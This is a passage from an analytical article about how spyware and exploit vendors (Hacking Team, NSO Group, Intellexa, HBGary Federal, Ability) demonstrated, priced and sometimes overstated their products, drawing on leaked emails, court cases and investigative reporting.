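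COSEINC, a Singapore consultancy, offered Hacking Team three exploits in 2014. Two used flaws that the software makers had already fixed. The third, which gave an attacker somewhat more control after breaking into Internet Explorer, cost 500,000 Singapore dollars, or about $360,000. Tsyrklevich thought COSEINC mainly wanted to sell off old or overpriced exploits. The Israeli firm Ability offered an exploit for Flash on Macs, which Hacking Team found too expensive.

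In its worst purchase, Hacking Team appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from Manish Kumar of LEO Impact Security, despite his questionable credentials. Tsyrklevich, the only source for this episode, could not find out what it cost. A test like the one for Toropov's exploits ought to have caught a complete fake, so Hacking Team may have paid before testing or skipped the test. Akerlof's account of bad goods driving out good ones fits the firm's position fairly well, because established sellers preferred to deal directly with governments, which left Hacking Team to choose among small, unproven sellers.

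Hacking Team tried to get around the sellers by paying researchers directly. From about May 2013 it paid Rosario Valotta, an Italian researcher, €3,500 a month to look for browser flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed software random or malformed input until it crashes. He found many crashes, but few looked exploitable. One in Firefox looked promising, but the firm tried for months to turn it into a working exploit and failed. VUPEN exploited the same flaw to win at Pwn2Own in 2014.

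Hacking Team had more success contracting directly with a researcher. In 2014 it met Eugene Ching at a security conference in Singapore, where he impressed its staff with an early version of a Windows exploit. He left his job, set up a company called Qavar and took a one-year contract worth about $60,000. By April 2015 he was ready to deliver a finished exploit, which earned him a bonus of about $20,000. Under such a contract, the buyer pays for months of work that may produce nothing, but it can direct the research and avoids a broker's mark-up.

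### Selling zero-days it struggled to find

Hacking Team promised its customers a steady supply of exploits. In late 2011 a South Korean customer accepted an offer to monitor ten targets at once, on Windows computers and several kinds of phone, with a year of zero-day exploits and maintenance included. The customer may not have compared the offer closely with others. *What We Know About the South Korea NIS's Use of Hacking Team's RCS* (2015), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found that the local reseller had arranged a meeting with Hacking Team before any with its competitors. The customer was also in a hurry to spend its budget by December 20. The Register reported that the Czech Republic paid more than €80,000 a year for access to the firm's collection of exploits.

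Yet in 2013 Hacking Team's chief executive, David Vincenzetti, wrote that the company had trouble finding new exploits and urgently needed new suppliers. NSO Group and Gamma advertised their zero-days prominently, which according to Tsyrklevich put Hacking Team on the defensive with prospective customers. Customers in Mexico, where NSO signed a $32 million contract with the Attorney General's office in 2014, were fascinated by the promise of complete access to a target's phone. Forbidden Stories' *Spying on Mexican journalists* recounts that Hacking Team's salespeople there spoke of "debunking the NSO myth".

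The firm may have lost sales in the United States because of the shortage. The FBI had used Remote Control System since 2011. By 2015 it wanted a better way to reach people who used Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity and location, because they made up 60% of its targets. Hacking Team's slides described a way to watch Tor users, but the Tor Project's *Preliminary analysis of Hacking Team's slides* explained that it worked only after the firm had broken into the user's computer. The firm had begun negotiating in December 2014 for the $105,000 Firefox exploit, which it hoped to adapt into a better method because Tor's browser is built on Firefox. The talks dragged on, and the broker sold the exploit to someone else. The FBI went to another vendor. A Hacking Team executive attributed this to budget timing, though he also wrote that the FBI considered the product "nice to have" and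 used a different system for critical operations, according to The Intercept (2015).

The FBI's judgment rested on about four years of use. Most other agencies in the emails had seen only a demonstration.

### Impressed audiences and few confirmed sales

Hacking Team demonstrated its product around the world, and its staff usually reported that the demonstrations went well. In 2013, after a session for the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, an engineer wrote that the detectives were "definitely impressed" and mostly asked about the law. MuckRock's *Did Hacking Team give your local police a product demo?* uncovered that email and a 2014 conference program that advertised a "live demonstration of latest attack techniques". An employee who met two officers of a Belarusian intelligence agency in Doha in October 2014 reported that they were also "impressed". Dawn found a similar report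 about India's Cabinet Secretariat.

These reports came from people selling a product, but some customers said much the same. An officer of Britain's National Crime Agency wrote in early 2015 that a demonstration had "proved to be a real eye opener". In April he asked for a quote for a basic version that would only record keystrokes. By late May the agency could not arrange a meeting. London's Metropolitan Police had gone further. It planned a trial in 2013 and then a £385,000 purchase, which it halted in May 2014 after internal reviews. The Intercept's *Hacking Team Emails Expose Proposed Death Squad Deal, Secret U.K. Sales Push* (2015) attributed the British hesitation to doubts about whether the technology was legal.

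American prosecutors had similar doubts. The best test in the archive was one discussed by the district attorney's office in San Bernardino, California. It wanted to ask a judge for a warrant to try the software on a "known bad guy" and to buy only if it worked and the judge was satisfied about privacy. This would have shown whether the software worked on a phone that had not been prepared for a demonstration. The office later said it had never bought the product. The Manhattan district attorney's office, which saw a demonstration in 2015, and the New York police both asked whether the software could get past an iPhone's protections remotely. Hacking Team offered to monitor iPhones, but Tsyrklevich concluded that it could not obtain remote exploits for them.

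Some customers wanted demonstrations in their own countries. The Rapid Action Battalion (RAB), a Bangladeshi paramilitary force known for torture and killings, asked for "a practical demonstration" in local conditions, and a Hacking Team representative gave one at its headquarters in Dhaka in May 2015. The next month, the reseller reported that he was also "pushing RAB to select our offer through our personal relationship". In Georgia, the Ministry of Internal Affairs invited the firm's salespeople to Tbilisi for a two-day demonstration and later refused to confirm any purchase, according to OCCRP's *Online Surveillance Firm ‘Hacking Team’ Gets Hacked*.

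None of the demonstrations in Florida, New York, Doha, London, Dhaka and Tbilisi led to a sale that reporters could confirm. Several of these deals stalled over legal questions, which a good demonstration could not settle. Demonstrations may still have helped sell the product elsewhere, since the firm's many actual customers had probably seen one too. In Mexico, Tomás Zerón, an official who liked the product, promoted it to state prosecutors across the country.

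A demonstration by trained engineers also shows little about what the customer's own staff can do. Sudan's intelligence service paid €960,000 for the system. At a training session in January 2014, an engineer found that 90% of attendees had trouble typing a username. A US Army unit bought a system in 2011 but never got permission to run an internet line to the office where the system was to be installed. Giancarlo Russo, the chief operating officer, compared the firm to Ferrari, which can teach a buyer to drive but cannot promise a win.

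### An acceptance test with a distracted customer

One leaked email describes demonstrations that went wrong. The writer and a colleague, Serge, had just run tests for a customer code-named VIKIS in what the firm called a "DAP", apparently a delivery acceptance procedure. The customer came to see whether the spyware infected computers and stayed hidden from antivirus programs.

The first item was a method of infecting the part of a computer that starts before Windows. The computer froze, and after a restart no spyware was running. The engineer installed it by hand while Serge distracted the customer. On a Mac, the antivirus program AVG displayed a warning, which the engineer closed while the customer was listening to Serge. On a Windows computer, Norton repeatedly detected the spyware, so Serge distracted the customer again while the engineer set Norton to trust it. On another, Bitdefender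 gave no warning, but the spyware collected only a few kinds of information and returned an empty password field. The customer did not notice, and the engineers moved on.

Three other tests went smoothly, two of them against well-known antivirus programs. So the product was real and sometimes worked as promised. But four of the seven items in the email had problems, and the customer doesn't seem to have learned about any of them.

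Hacking Team had tested Toropov's exploit for three days without him in the room before buying it, but when it was the seller, it kept its own engineers at the keyboard. This turned an acceptance test that should have been strong evidence into a staged demonstration. The customer could have gotten better evidence from the same equipment and list of tests by asking the engineers to leave. The email's writer described the test to colleagues matter-of-factly, with no sign of expecting trouble, which suggests that this may not have been the only time, though one email cannot establish how common it was.

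Even an honest test would have missed features that Hacking Team had not told its customers about. Vice described an internal "Crisis Procedure" that let staff trace a leaked copy of the spyware to the customer by a hidden mark, then shut down a server that the customer's surveillance depended on.

### How reports of abuse brought in business

In October 2012 Citizen Lab and Bloomberg linked Hacking Team's spyware to an attack on a pro-democracy activist in the United Arab Emirates. In internal emails, a developer acknowledged that the activist's device had downloaded the spyware from "our old demo server". Later reports covered journalists from Morocco and Ethiopia, among others. Tsyrklevich concluded that the reports did little damage to the firm's relationships and brought it business by raising its profile.

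The clearest example of bad press helping Hacking Team is an email from Alex Velasco, who represented the firm in North America. He wrote that an FBI center that deals with interception technology got in touch in 2014, after a highly critical Citizen Lab report, "to see if it was true". He added, "Thank you Citizen Lab!!" A rival's bad press could help as well. When reports in 2012 said that Bahrain had used Gamma's FinFisher spyware against activists, a Hacking Team account manager circulated the link with the comment "rumor has it, there's an opportunity in Bahrain". Bahrain's Ministry of Defense bought Remote Control System in 2013, according to a separate investigation by The Intercept (2015).

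A report of abuse can persuade a buyer because it comes from people who have no wish to help the seller. It describes a real target, whom the customer chose, and a real infection or attempt. Citizen Lab noted that the leak later confirmed as customers all the countries it had identified, so agencies that treated its research as reliable product information were right. But such a report also hurts the seller, because it shows that somebody detected a product that is supposed to stay hidden. Hacking Team seems to have understood this, because its first concern after such stories was to reassure people that the product still worked.

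Velasco's email is one salesman's account of why a customer called, and other evidence points the other way. In the fall of 2014 the Italian government froze all of the firm's exports over human rights concerns. Vincenzetti warned that the company had about two million in funds and was spending 500,000 a month, so it would run out in roughly four months. The government lifted the freeze that November after heavy lobbying. Hacking Team cut off Sudan the same month, while a United Nations panel was asking about its sales there. It also suspended Ethiopia in 2015, after the client reused an email address, which helped Citizen Lab connect two attacks. Executives were angrier about the carelessness than about the journalists, and one noted that "700k is a relevant sum". A few weeks later, they offered Ethiopia a new contract with more training, which could add hundreds of thousands of euros to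 the bill.

The leak exposed the firm's customers, prices and exploits, but did not put it out of business. *From Hacking Team to hacked team to...?* (Kafka, 2018) reported that Remote Control System had turned up in 14 countries at the beginning of 2018. The company now operates as Memento Labs. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* describes a wave of attacks that the security firm detected in March 2025, which used a zero-day to escape Chrome's sandbox. In some of the intrusions, Kaspersky also found Dante, a newer spyware product made by Memento Labs, according to Help Net Security's *Italian-made spyware Dante linked to Chrome zero-day exploitation campaign*.

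## NSO Group and Intellexa: infecting a phone in front of the customer

*The rise and fall of NSO Group* (Travère, 2021) reports that Hacking Team was so worried about NSO Group, a rival, that it tried to get into the firm's product demonstrations. Three Israelis had founded NSO Group in 2010, and it focused almost entirely on phones. Early versions of its spyware, Pegasus, needed the target to click on a link. Later versions could infect some phones without the owner doing anything, which is called a zero-click infection. This suits a sales meeting because the customer can watch the contents of an untouched phone appear on a screen.

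### The visitor's second iPhone

In Motherboard's *They Got ‘Everything’*, an Israeli entrepreneur anonymously describes one such meeting, at which NSO's representatives asked to demonstrate Pegasus on his own phone. He agreed, but told them to use a second iPhone he had brought, which had a foreign number. He gave them the number and put the phone on the desk. After "five or seven minutes", without him clicking on anything, the phone's screen appeared on a large display in the room. He watched someone open his messages and emails, and the representatives also accessed the phone's microphone and camera.

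This demonstration was better evidence than VUPEN's video or the tests that Hacking Team's engineers ran while distracting their customer. The visitor owned the phone and chose it himself, so NSO had little chance to prepare it. He could also recognize his own messages.

However, Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* explains that Pegasus checks a phone before trying to infect it, then suggests a method that should work. A salesperson could therefore learn that a visitor's phone was a poor candidate and ask for a different one. Nothing in the entrepreneur's account suggests that this happened to him, but someone who sees one successful infection does not know how many phones NSO has turned down.

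He also could not tell from how far away the attack would have worked. NSO's product literature described both remote methods and methods that required the operator to be near the phone. The representatives asked only for a phone number, which suggests a remote attack, but the phone was in NSO's own meeting room. An agency that wanted to reach someone abroad would have learned more from a test on a phone left at home.

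The representatives volunteered to the visitor that NSO's engineers were in a constant "war" with phone makers, who kept fixing the security flaws that Pegasus used. This weakness was real, and it also gave customers a reason to keep paying NSO.

### Rehearsals and failed attempts

Amnesty's reconstruction, published in July 2026, draws on NSO manuals, presentations and testimony that came out in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO. They show that NSO kept separate Pegasus systems for sales demonstrations, with names such as "Sales 3" and "Sales 6". In one message, a pre-sales engineer announced a demonstration the next morning for a potential client visiting Israel. The engineer listed the system and the three methods to be used, two of which required no click from the target.

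Some attempts failed. On May 9, 2019, an NSO sales representative sent the company's support center a screenshot of an unsuccessful attempt on a US phone number the representative used. Customers do not see failures in rehearsal, so attempts probably succeeded more often in front of customers than they would in use. The documents do not give either success rate.

NSO's demonstrations on its salespeople's phones later helped to authenticate a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that its customers had apparently selected as targets. A group of news organizations, working with Amnesty, reported on the list in 2021. NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its technology. Amnesty has now matched phone numbers and dates in NSO's own demonstration records to two groups of numbers on the list, which it identifies with Sales 3 and Sales 6.

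### A brochure for the New York police

NSO also looked for customers among American police forces. In August 2015 a manager in a counterterrorism program that the Department of Homeland Security administers for northern New Jersey invited local agencies to a demonstration at the Rutgers School of Criminal Justice. In his email, which Motherboard obtained, he said the audience would include "NYPD intel", probably the New York police department's Intelligence Bureau. Other invitations went to a county prosecutor's office and to the police in Paterson, a city of just over 150,000 people.

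The attached brochure carried the logo of WestBridge, NSO's North American branch. It advertised a way to "Turn Your Target's Smartphone into an Intelligence Gold Mine" and listed the data the buyer would get, including calls, contacts, emails, WhatsApp messages and the phone's location. This list covers what the software collects once it is on a phone, but a police force would also need to know how often attempts to install it succeed and whether a judge would allow its use.

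Motherboard did not report a purchase by the New York police. An officer in San Diego called the product "awesome" in an email about another NSO pitch. The Drug Enforcement Administration saw a demonstration and decided the product cost too much.

### The FBI pays $5 million for a test

Israel had insisted that Pegasus not work on phones with US numbers, to avoid angering an ally. In January 2022 the New York Times revealed that Israel had made an exception. According to 9to5Mac's summary of the investigation, NSO could offer a special version called Phantom, but only to US government agencies. The Secret Service and the US military held talks with the company, and the FBI bought a license. The bureau tested the software from 2019 to 2021, according to *FBI Purchased and Tested Phone-Hacking Spyware “Pegasus” for Domestic Surveillance* (2022), a summary by the American privacy group EPIC.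 The FBI paid about $5 million.

NSO had first shown the FBI that Phantom could attack a phone with a US number. WhatsApp's parent company, Facebook (now Meta), came across this attack while suing NSO, and its lawyers apparently took it as proof that NSO was lying when it said Pegasus could not target US numbers. The Times, as quoted by Gizmodo, found that NSO had used the number in its demonstrations for the FBI. The number that failed in May 2019 may be the same one, though Amnesty does not make that connection.

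Most sellers in this market have reason to exaggerate what they can do, but NSO publicly understated its ability to hack US numbers. It told Motherboard in 2018 that its product could not work in the United States. NSO could defend the statement by saying that Phantom was a different product, though Amnesty concludes from the court documents that the block on US numbers was a policy, not a technical limit. The denial reassured governments and critics, and NSO demonstrated the ability privately to the one group of customers allowed to buy it.

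After the Times report, the FBI said that it had bought the license for "product testing and evaluation only". Internal documents later contradicted this in part by showing that the bureau had explored using the software in criminal investigations, according to EPIC's *FBI Explored Using Spyware “Pegasus” for Criminal Investigations* (2022). FedScoop reported that the FBI decided in July 2021 not to use it, after months of testing and an internal push to deploy it. By then, several news stories had described governments abusing Pegasus. That November, the US Commerce Department put NSO on a blacklist that restricts American companies' business with it.

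None of these accounts suggests that Phantom failed the FBI's tests. Officials are unlikely to have pushed to deploy a product that did not work, so their support is better evidence of its quality than the demonstration was. The obstacles were mainly legal and political, as they were with Hacking Team's British and American prospects.

The FBI paid NSO about $5 million for a license, and its own staff tested the product at length, which most buyers in this market don't get to do. The FBI never used the product in an investigation, but it had to pay whether or not it did. If most of the price had depended on deployment, NSO would have carried the risk that the product would go unused.

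### What a Pegasus customer controls

Amnesty found that even after a sale, NSO kept control of much of the system that had infected a phone in five minutes in front of the customer. The customer's staff used a dashboard on their own premises to choose targets and read the stolen data, which the customer stored on local servers. NSO wrote the exploits and ran the servers and accounts that delivered them. It anonymously registered separate servers and accounts for each customer and seems to have paid for many of the servers in cryptocurrency. A support center watched for security alerts from every customer's system around the clock. According to NSO's documents, its staff could not see the data customers collected.

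This arrangement largely solves the problem Arrow described. Unlike Hacking Team when it tested Toropov's exploit, a Pegasus customer sees only a general label for the method, such as "iOS Covert", and has little access to the exploit itself. NSO can therefore demonstrate any number of successful infections without giving the exploit away.

The customer also depends on NSO, because any update from Apple or Google can disable an exploit, and NSO then has to supply another. NSO introduced its first zero-click method for a broad range of Android phones around January 2018. Its customers used one iPhone method heavily in 2019, until an Apple update blocked it that August, probably without Apple knowing that NSO was using it. NSO had new iPhone methods in 2020 and 2021. A government that bought Pegasus after a demonstration in 2018 was therefore probably relying on different exploits two years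 later, so at the demonstration it needed to judge whether NSO's engineers could keep finding new ones.

NSO's staffing offered some evidence of its technical ability. A person familiar with the company told Motherboard in 2018 that about 250 of its 600 employees worked in research and development. By 2020, according to Travère, the share had risen to more than two-thirds of 750 employees. Headcount is a crude measure, but it costs far more to fake than a demonstration.

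Licenses limited how many phones a customer could target, how many it could infect at once, and the countries where it could do so. The person familiar with NSO said the usual allowance was 15 to 30 phones per customer, and 350 to 500 worldwide. The person also said that if NSO's staff found misuse, the company could shut down the customer's system remotely.

Customers could also run their own tests. Pegasus normally limited repeated attempts on the same phone, because each one risks discovery, but an NSO employee testified that customers could exempt their own test phones. They could have learned much more from these tests than from the sales meeting. If a customer infected 30 assorted phones without a failure, for example, they could be fairly confident that the true success rate was above 90%, at least for phones like those, because a product with a 90% rate would have only about a 4%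 chance of doing that. But the testimony concerns customers who already had the system, so their results came too late to affect the decision to buy.

### What Pegasus cost

The WhatsApp documents that Amnesty analyzed describe the limits in NSO's licenses but give no prices. Reporters have found a few from other sources.

| Date | Customer | Reported price | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Mexico's Attorney General | $32 million | Pegasus contract |
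| 2016 | Price list | $650,000, plus $500,000 for installation | Spying on 10 iPhones |
| 2017 | Saudi Arabia | $55 million | Pegasus contract |
| 2019 | FBI | About $5 million | License to test Phantom |

OCCRP's *How Does Pegasus Work?* cites the New York Times for the 2016 prices, and Travère cites Israeli news reports for the Saudi figure. Including installation, the first ten iPhones cost $115,000 each. NSO's revenue in 2020 was $243 million, or about $490,000 to $690,000 a phone if its customers' total allowance was still 350 to 500 phones. The allowance had probably grown by then, so the real figure may have been much lower.

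For this money, customers got a product that worked as demonstrated, at least some of the time. By 2021 Amnesty had documented dozens of iPhone infections, including on new models running Apple's latest software. The phones belonged to real targets, whom neither NSO nor the investigators had picked for a demonstration. Nobody outside NSO and its customers knows how many attempts failed, so these cases don't show the success rate.

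As with Hacking Team, such findings seem to have brought in business. In 2016 Citizen Lab reported that someone had tried to use Pegasus to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. The person familiar with the company said that more potential customers approached NSO after that report. This is one person's account, but it matches what Velasco wrote about the FBI and Hacking Team.

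### WhatsApp takes NSO to court

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, after an attack through its service on about 1,400 people. A federal court in California found NSO liable in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, according to Puresource News. Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million that October, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. This reduced them from more than 370 times the compensation to about nine times. The final judgment was $4,447,190, roughly a week of NSO's 2020 revenue.

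The judge's other order could cost NSO much more. She permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp and its users. Bloomberg Law's *NSO Group Set to Be Blocked From WhatsApp Over Phone Hacking* (2025) reported that under the injunction, NSO may not create WhatsApp accounts, develop software that interacts with the service or collect data from it without permission. NSO had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", in a filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

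The court record suggests that Pegasus did depend heavily on WhatsApp for a time, even though a company fighting an injunction has reason to exaggerate the harm it would do. From 2018 to 2020, all of NSO's zero-click methods for Android went through WhatsApp. A customer who watched NSO extract data from an Android phone that nobody had touched in those years could not have known from the demonstration that WhatsApp could disable the product by fixing its own software.

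In December 2025 Judge Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction while NSO appealed, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). In May 2026 the digital-rights group Access Now led eleven organizations, including the Committee to Protect Journalists, in asking the appeals court to keep the injunction in place (CPJ, 2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

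Meta returned to Judge Hamilton in June 2026 to ask her to hold NSO in contempt. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reported Meta's claim that WhatsApp had disrupted new attempts, linked to NSO, to trick users into clicking on malicious links. She refused on October 16. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, explains that WhatsApp relied on a written statement by one of Meta's security engineers, who had found 23 new accounts with features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not say exactly how he had found them, because spyware firms could use the information to avoid detection. The judge called this "a calculated risk" and found that the evidence was not clear and convincing.

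Like someone selling an exploit, WhatsApp had detection methods that would lose their value once it revealed them, so it asked the judge to accept their results largely on trust. She declined, and her decision leaves open whether NSO broke the injunction. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 because it feared having to expose similar information.

### Dilian's van in Cyprus

NSO gave its demonstrations in private, but Tal Dilian, who owned Intellexa, let the press see his equipment. Dilian had commanded an elite Israeli intelligence unit and helped to found Circles, a company known for locating phones. In August 2019 Forbes ran an article about his surveillance van in Cyprus. According to Commsrisk's *‘Spy Van’ Used for Illegal Phone Interceptions in Cyprus*, Dilian claimed that the van's equipment could get into "any smartphone within a 1-kilometer radius" and extract its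 messages, calls and contacts at the click of a button. The phone's owner would not have to click on anything.

This claim went well beyond what a demonstration could prove. Breaking into a few phones at short range doesn't show that the equipment works on "any smartphone" or from a kilometer away. Unlike NSO's visitor, readers of the article could not offer a phone of their own, so they had to rely on Dilian's word and what he chose to let the reporter see.

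The article caused a controversy in Cyprus, and police confiscated the van and its equipment. Potential customers could read Dilian's words as an advertisement, but he had also stated publicly, where the police could see it, that he had equipment for breaking into phones on the island. Cyprus later fined his company.

Dilian's business had other reasons to avoid attention that year. In the summer and fall of 2019, a company he owned installed new Wi-Fi equipment at Larnaca, Cyprus's main airport. The equipment included three access points that took personal information from more than 9 million mobile devices, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ).

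### Predator and the Greek trial

Intellexa's main product was Predator, spyware that competed with Pegasus. Like the brokers' price lists, a leaked Intellexa offer shows the asking price, not what any customer paid.

Again, the best evidence that Predator worked came from people who had not agreed to a demonstration. In 2022, a Greek financial journalist and opposition party leader Nikos Androulakis both said they had been targets. The head of the Greek intelligence service lost his job over the scandal. The US government sanctioned Dilian in 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Tal Dilian*.

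On February 26, 2026, a court in Athens convicted Dilian and three others of misdemeanors over the wiretapping. ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026) identifies the others as Sara Hamou, his ex-wife and business partner; Felix Bitzios, an Intellexa executive; and Yiannis Lavranos, who owned the Greek security firm that bought Predator. Each was sentenced to 126 years and eight months but would serve at most eight years, according to Maltezou and Souliotis of Reuters. The court suspended the sentences pending an appeal and asked prosecutors to look into more serious offenses, possibly including espionage.

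Whether the Greek state was the final customer is still in dispute. Greece's Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials of wrongdoing in July 2024, according to Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026). Dilian said after his conviction that he would "not be a scapegoat". In July 2026 a lawyer for the victims asked the Supreme Court prosecutor to reopen the case, citing an Israeli court filing in which Dilian said he had sold Predator to Greek authorities, according to Carassava's *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (2026). The prosecutor declined in August, according to iefimerida's *Ο εισαγγελέας του Αρείου Πάγου δεν ανασύρει από το αρχείο τη δικογραφία* (2026).

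Dilian has an interest in saying his customer was a government, since this makes the sale look more legitimate and shifts blame for how the buyer used the product. But saying so is also risky for him, because other governments may not want to buy from someone who names his customers in court.

Eight victims have also sued Intellexa and people they believe to be linked to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). The criminal appeal is due to begin on December 11, 2026, according to the columnist Kontiadis in *Σκάνδαλο υποκλοπών* (2026).

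### Did the publicity pay?

The Forbes article about the van led directly to the loss of Dilian's van, a police inquiry and the fines. It did not directly cause the American sanctions or the Greek convictions. The Greek case arose because somebody used Predator against journalists, politicians and officials, and it could have happened without the article. The publicity may have made Dilian better known to investigators, but that is hard to measure.

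The earnings are even harder to trace because no known contract can be linked to the article. Judging by NSO's prices, one extra sale worth a few million dollars might have covered the direct costs. But ICIJ reported that Dilian had become very rich by exporting spyware from Cyprus. The police inquiry threatened his position there, and by the time of the Greek scandal, the Intellexa company at its center was based in Athens. If the article helped drive him out of Cyprus, it probably cost him more than it earned him.

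Trade events also gave him a cheaper way to find customers. NSO and Intellexa both promoted their products at the same one, according to Mother Jones (2026), whose article was mainly about a competitor there that had stayed out of the news. A government that learned of Intellexa from Forbes would presumably still have wanted a private demonstration before it paid, so the Forbes article could at best have introduced the company. NSO had little presence on the web and attended only selected trade shows, but it found enough customers to bring in $243 million in a year.

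## HBGary Federal and Ability: two sellers accused of overstating what they could do

In early 2011, Aaron Barr said that he had identified the leaders of Anonymous, a loose group of hackers who had attacked companies that refused to support WikiLeaks. He was advertising an ability he may not have had at all, whereas the spyware that NSO and Intellexa sold infected real targets' phones at least some of the time. Barr was chief executive of HBGary Federal, which sold digital tools to the US government. He had earlier analyzed intercepted communications for the US Navy and then worked for the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, according to Salon (2012).

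### Matching nicknames to names

In *How one man tracked down Anonymous*, Anderson used the company's leaked emails to reconstruct how Barr worked. Barr believed he could learn what people try to hide by looking at their friends. For example, if 24 people on a social network listed Auburn, New York, as their hometown, and 60 others were each friends with more than five of them, Barr would conclude that all 60 came from Auburn.

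Barr then joined Anonymous's chat rooms under false names and tried to use timing to link the people there to social media accounts. If someone wrote in the chat and a Twitter account mentioned the same topic a second later, he took this as a sign that one person was behind both. He also hoped to match the times when people entered the chat with their activity on Facebook. He came to believe that he had unmasked 80% to 90% of the leadership. He thought the three most important people were those known as Q, Owen and CommanderX, and that he had their real names.

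The programmer who worked with Barr told him that he was relying on "guilt by association" and that his numbers were too small to support his conclusions. The programmer put the chance that the analysis was right at less than 0.1%, but gave no calculation for that figure either.

The programmer's objection was serious. Suppose Barr compares one nickname with 1,000 Facebook accounts, one of which belongs to the right person, and an unrelated account matches by coincidence 1% of the time. He will find about ten false matches along with the true one, so each match has only about a 9% chance of being right. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise that to about 91%. But Barr's clues were probably not independent, because people who follow the same group tend to know each other and to go online when there is news about it. A mistake of this kind is far more serious in naming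 a suspect than in guessing the hometowns of 60 people.

The programmer also warned another company official that nobody had checked Barr's data, yet Barr "keeps briefing people and giving interviews".

### Publicity as a sales plan

Barr had already told a closed Justice Department conference that social media could be used to exploit targets "with 100 percent success". When the programmer said the work had no commercial prospects, Barr answered, "I will sell it." He wrote to colleagues that he wanted to demonstrate the method, not put anyone in jail, and that "the other customers will read between the lines".

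He proposed a talk about it at a security conference in San Francisco. To stir up interest, he planned to use one of his false identities to warn Anonymous about himself. He expected the resulting argument to attract reporters, who followed the group's chat rooms, and to bring "more business to us".

The Financial Times ran a story about Barr's claims on February 4, 2011. He soon heard from the FBI, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the US military, and arranged to meet the FBI. He apparently intended to withhold the names even at that meeting, which would have left the bureau with little to check. The FBI had recently carried out 40 search warrants against suspected members of Anonymous, so it may have known who was behind some of the nicknames. It could have tested Barr fairly easily by giving him only those nicknames and comparing his answers with its own.

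### The break-in at HBGary Federal

Anonymous acted before any such test could take place. On February 5 it flooded the company's network with traffic, and within a day it had replaced the company's website with a message mocking Barr. It read his correspondence unnoticed for 30 hours, then published more than 40,000 emails. Krebs on Security (2011) pointed out that the company was helping the government track down the same activists. One intruder expressed amazement that a security company's website had such a basic flaw.

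The break-in was embarrassing, but it did not show that Barr's names were wrong, since identifying people and protecting a website are different skills. Anonymous insisted that the names belonged to innocent people, but it would have had reason to deny a correct list too. One user gave a more specific reason for doubt. He said that the list included his girlfriend, that she had nothing to do with Anonymous, and that he had once used her computer to look at a Facebook group. If this was true, Barr had made the sort of mistake his programmer had predicted.

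The emails are stronger evidence of overstatement than anything Anonymous said, because they show that Barr knew about these objections and kept making his claims. They also suggest that he believed them. He risked misleading potential customers and newspaper readers, but no agency is known to have paid for the research.

HBGary, a separate company, owned part of HBGary Federal. Its president, Penny Leavy, went into the hackers' chat room to beg them to leave her company alone. She said she had not seen the list, and said of Barr that "we are kind of pissed at him right now". Barr resigned at the end of February. The defense contractor ManTech bought HBGary the following year.

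### A shell company with a deadline

Ability, a Tel Aviv company with about twelve employees, sold equipment for intercepting phone and satellite communications. In 2014 it offered Hacking Team an exploit. Its chief executive, Anatoly Hurgin, and its chief technology officer, Alexander Aurovsky, owned it equally. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused both men and the company of deceiving investors over a December 2015 merger with Cambridge Capital Acquisition Corporation, a listed shell company (*Complaint*, 2019). Cambridge had raised about $81 million from investors to buy another company, and had to return the money if it did not complete a deal by December 23, 2015.

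Hurgin and the chief executive of Cambridge first presented the merger to investors in September 2015. Ability forecast revenue of $108 million for 2016, but its existing and likely future orders totaled only about $47.5 million. Cambridge's chief executive reported that at least three potential investors did not believe the forecast. Investors also worried that the company depended on a burst of one-off projects in Latin America.

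In November the two men tried again with a presentation that answered these objections. Ability now had a new product, ULIN, short for Ultimate Interceptor, which would bring in recurring revenue. Hurgin called it a "game changer" that could intercept a target's phone from anywhere in the world. The presentation included two expected ULIN sales at $20 million each. It listed $148 million in orders and possible orders for 2016, or about $100 million after allowing for the chance that some would fall through.

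| Subject | What investors were told | What the SEC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| ULIN | Ability had developed it and owned it | Ability resold it under a three-year agreement and owed the owner half the revenue |
| Order backlog of $65.7 million | It consisted of signed purchase orders | Only 34% had signed orders |
| Largest customer, a Latin American police agency | More projects were likely | The managers who had agreed to most of the orders had lost their jobs |
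| Gross profit margin | ULIN would help raise it from 47% to 54% | ULIN's own margin was only 50%, so it could not do that |

The owner of ULIN was a company incorporated in Singapore 11 days before Hurgin signed the resale agreement. If Ability sold less than $10 million of ULIN in a year, it also owed the owner a penalty of 15% of the shortfall. For example, if it made a single $5 million sale in a year, it would owe the owner $2.5 million plus a $750,000 penalty, and keep $1.75 million before its own costs.

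Consultants hired by Cambridge discovered the problem with the backlog in August 2015 by asking for copies of the orders. In their report, they called the missing paperwork a possible "significant risk". Shareholders never received that report. They received a different adviser's opinion instead, which stated, based on what Ability's managers had said, that the whole backlog consisted of signed orders.

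The police agency accounted for about 80% of the backlog. Hurgin told investors that the agency was so excited it had extended its order to all 52 of the country's federal prisons, which would be worth about $104 million. According to the SEC, he already knew that the managers behind the unsigned orders had been dismissed after a notorious drug trafficker escaped from prison. Neither the presentation nor the complaint names the country. An investor who knew the country could have read about the escape in the news and asked how it affected the orders.

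Shareholders approved the merger on December 22, one day before the deadline. Hurgin and Aurovsky each received more than $9 million in cash. Ability never received about $39 million of the $51.5 million it had expected from the police agency.

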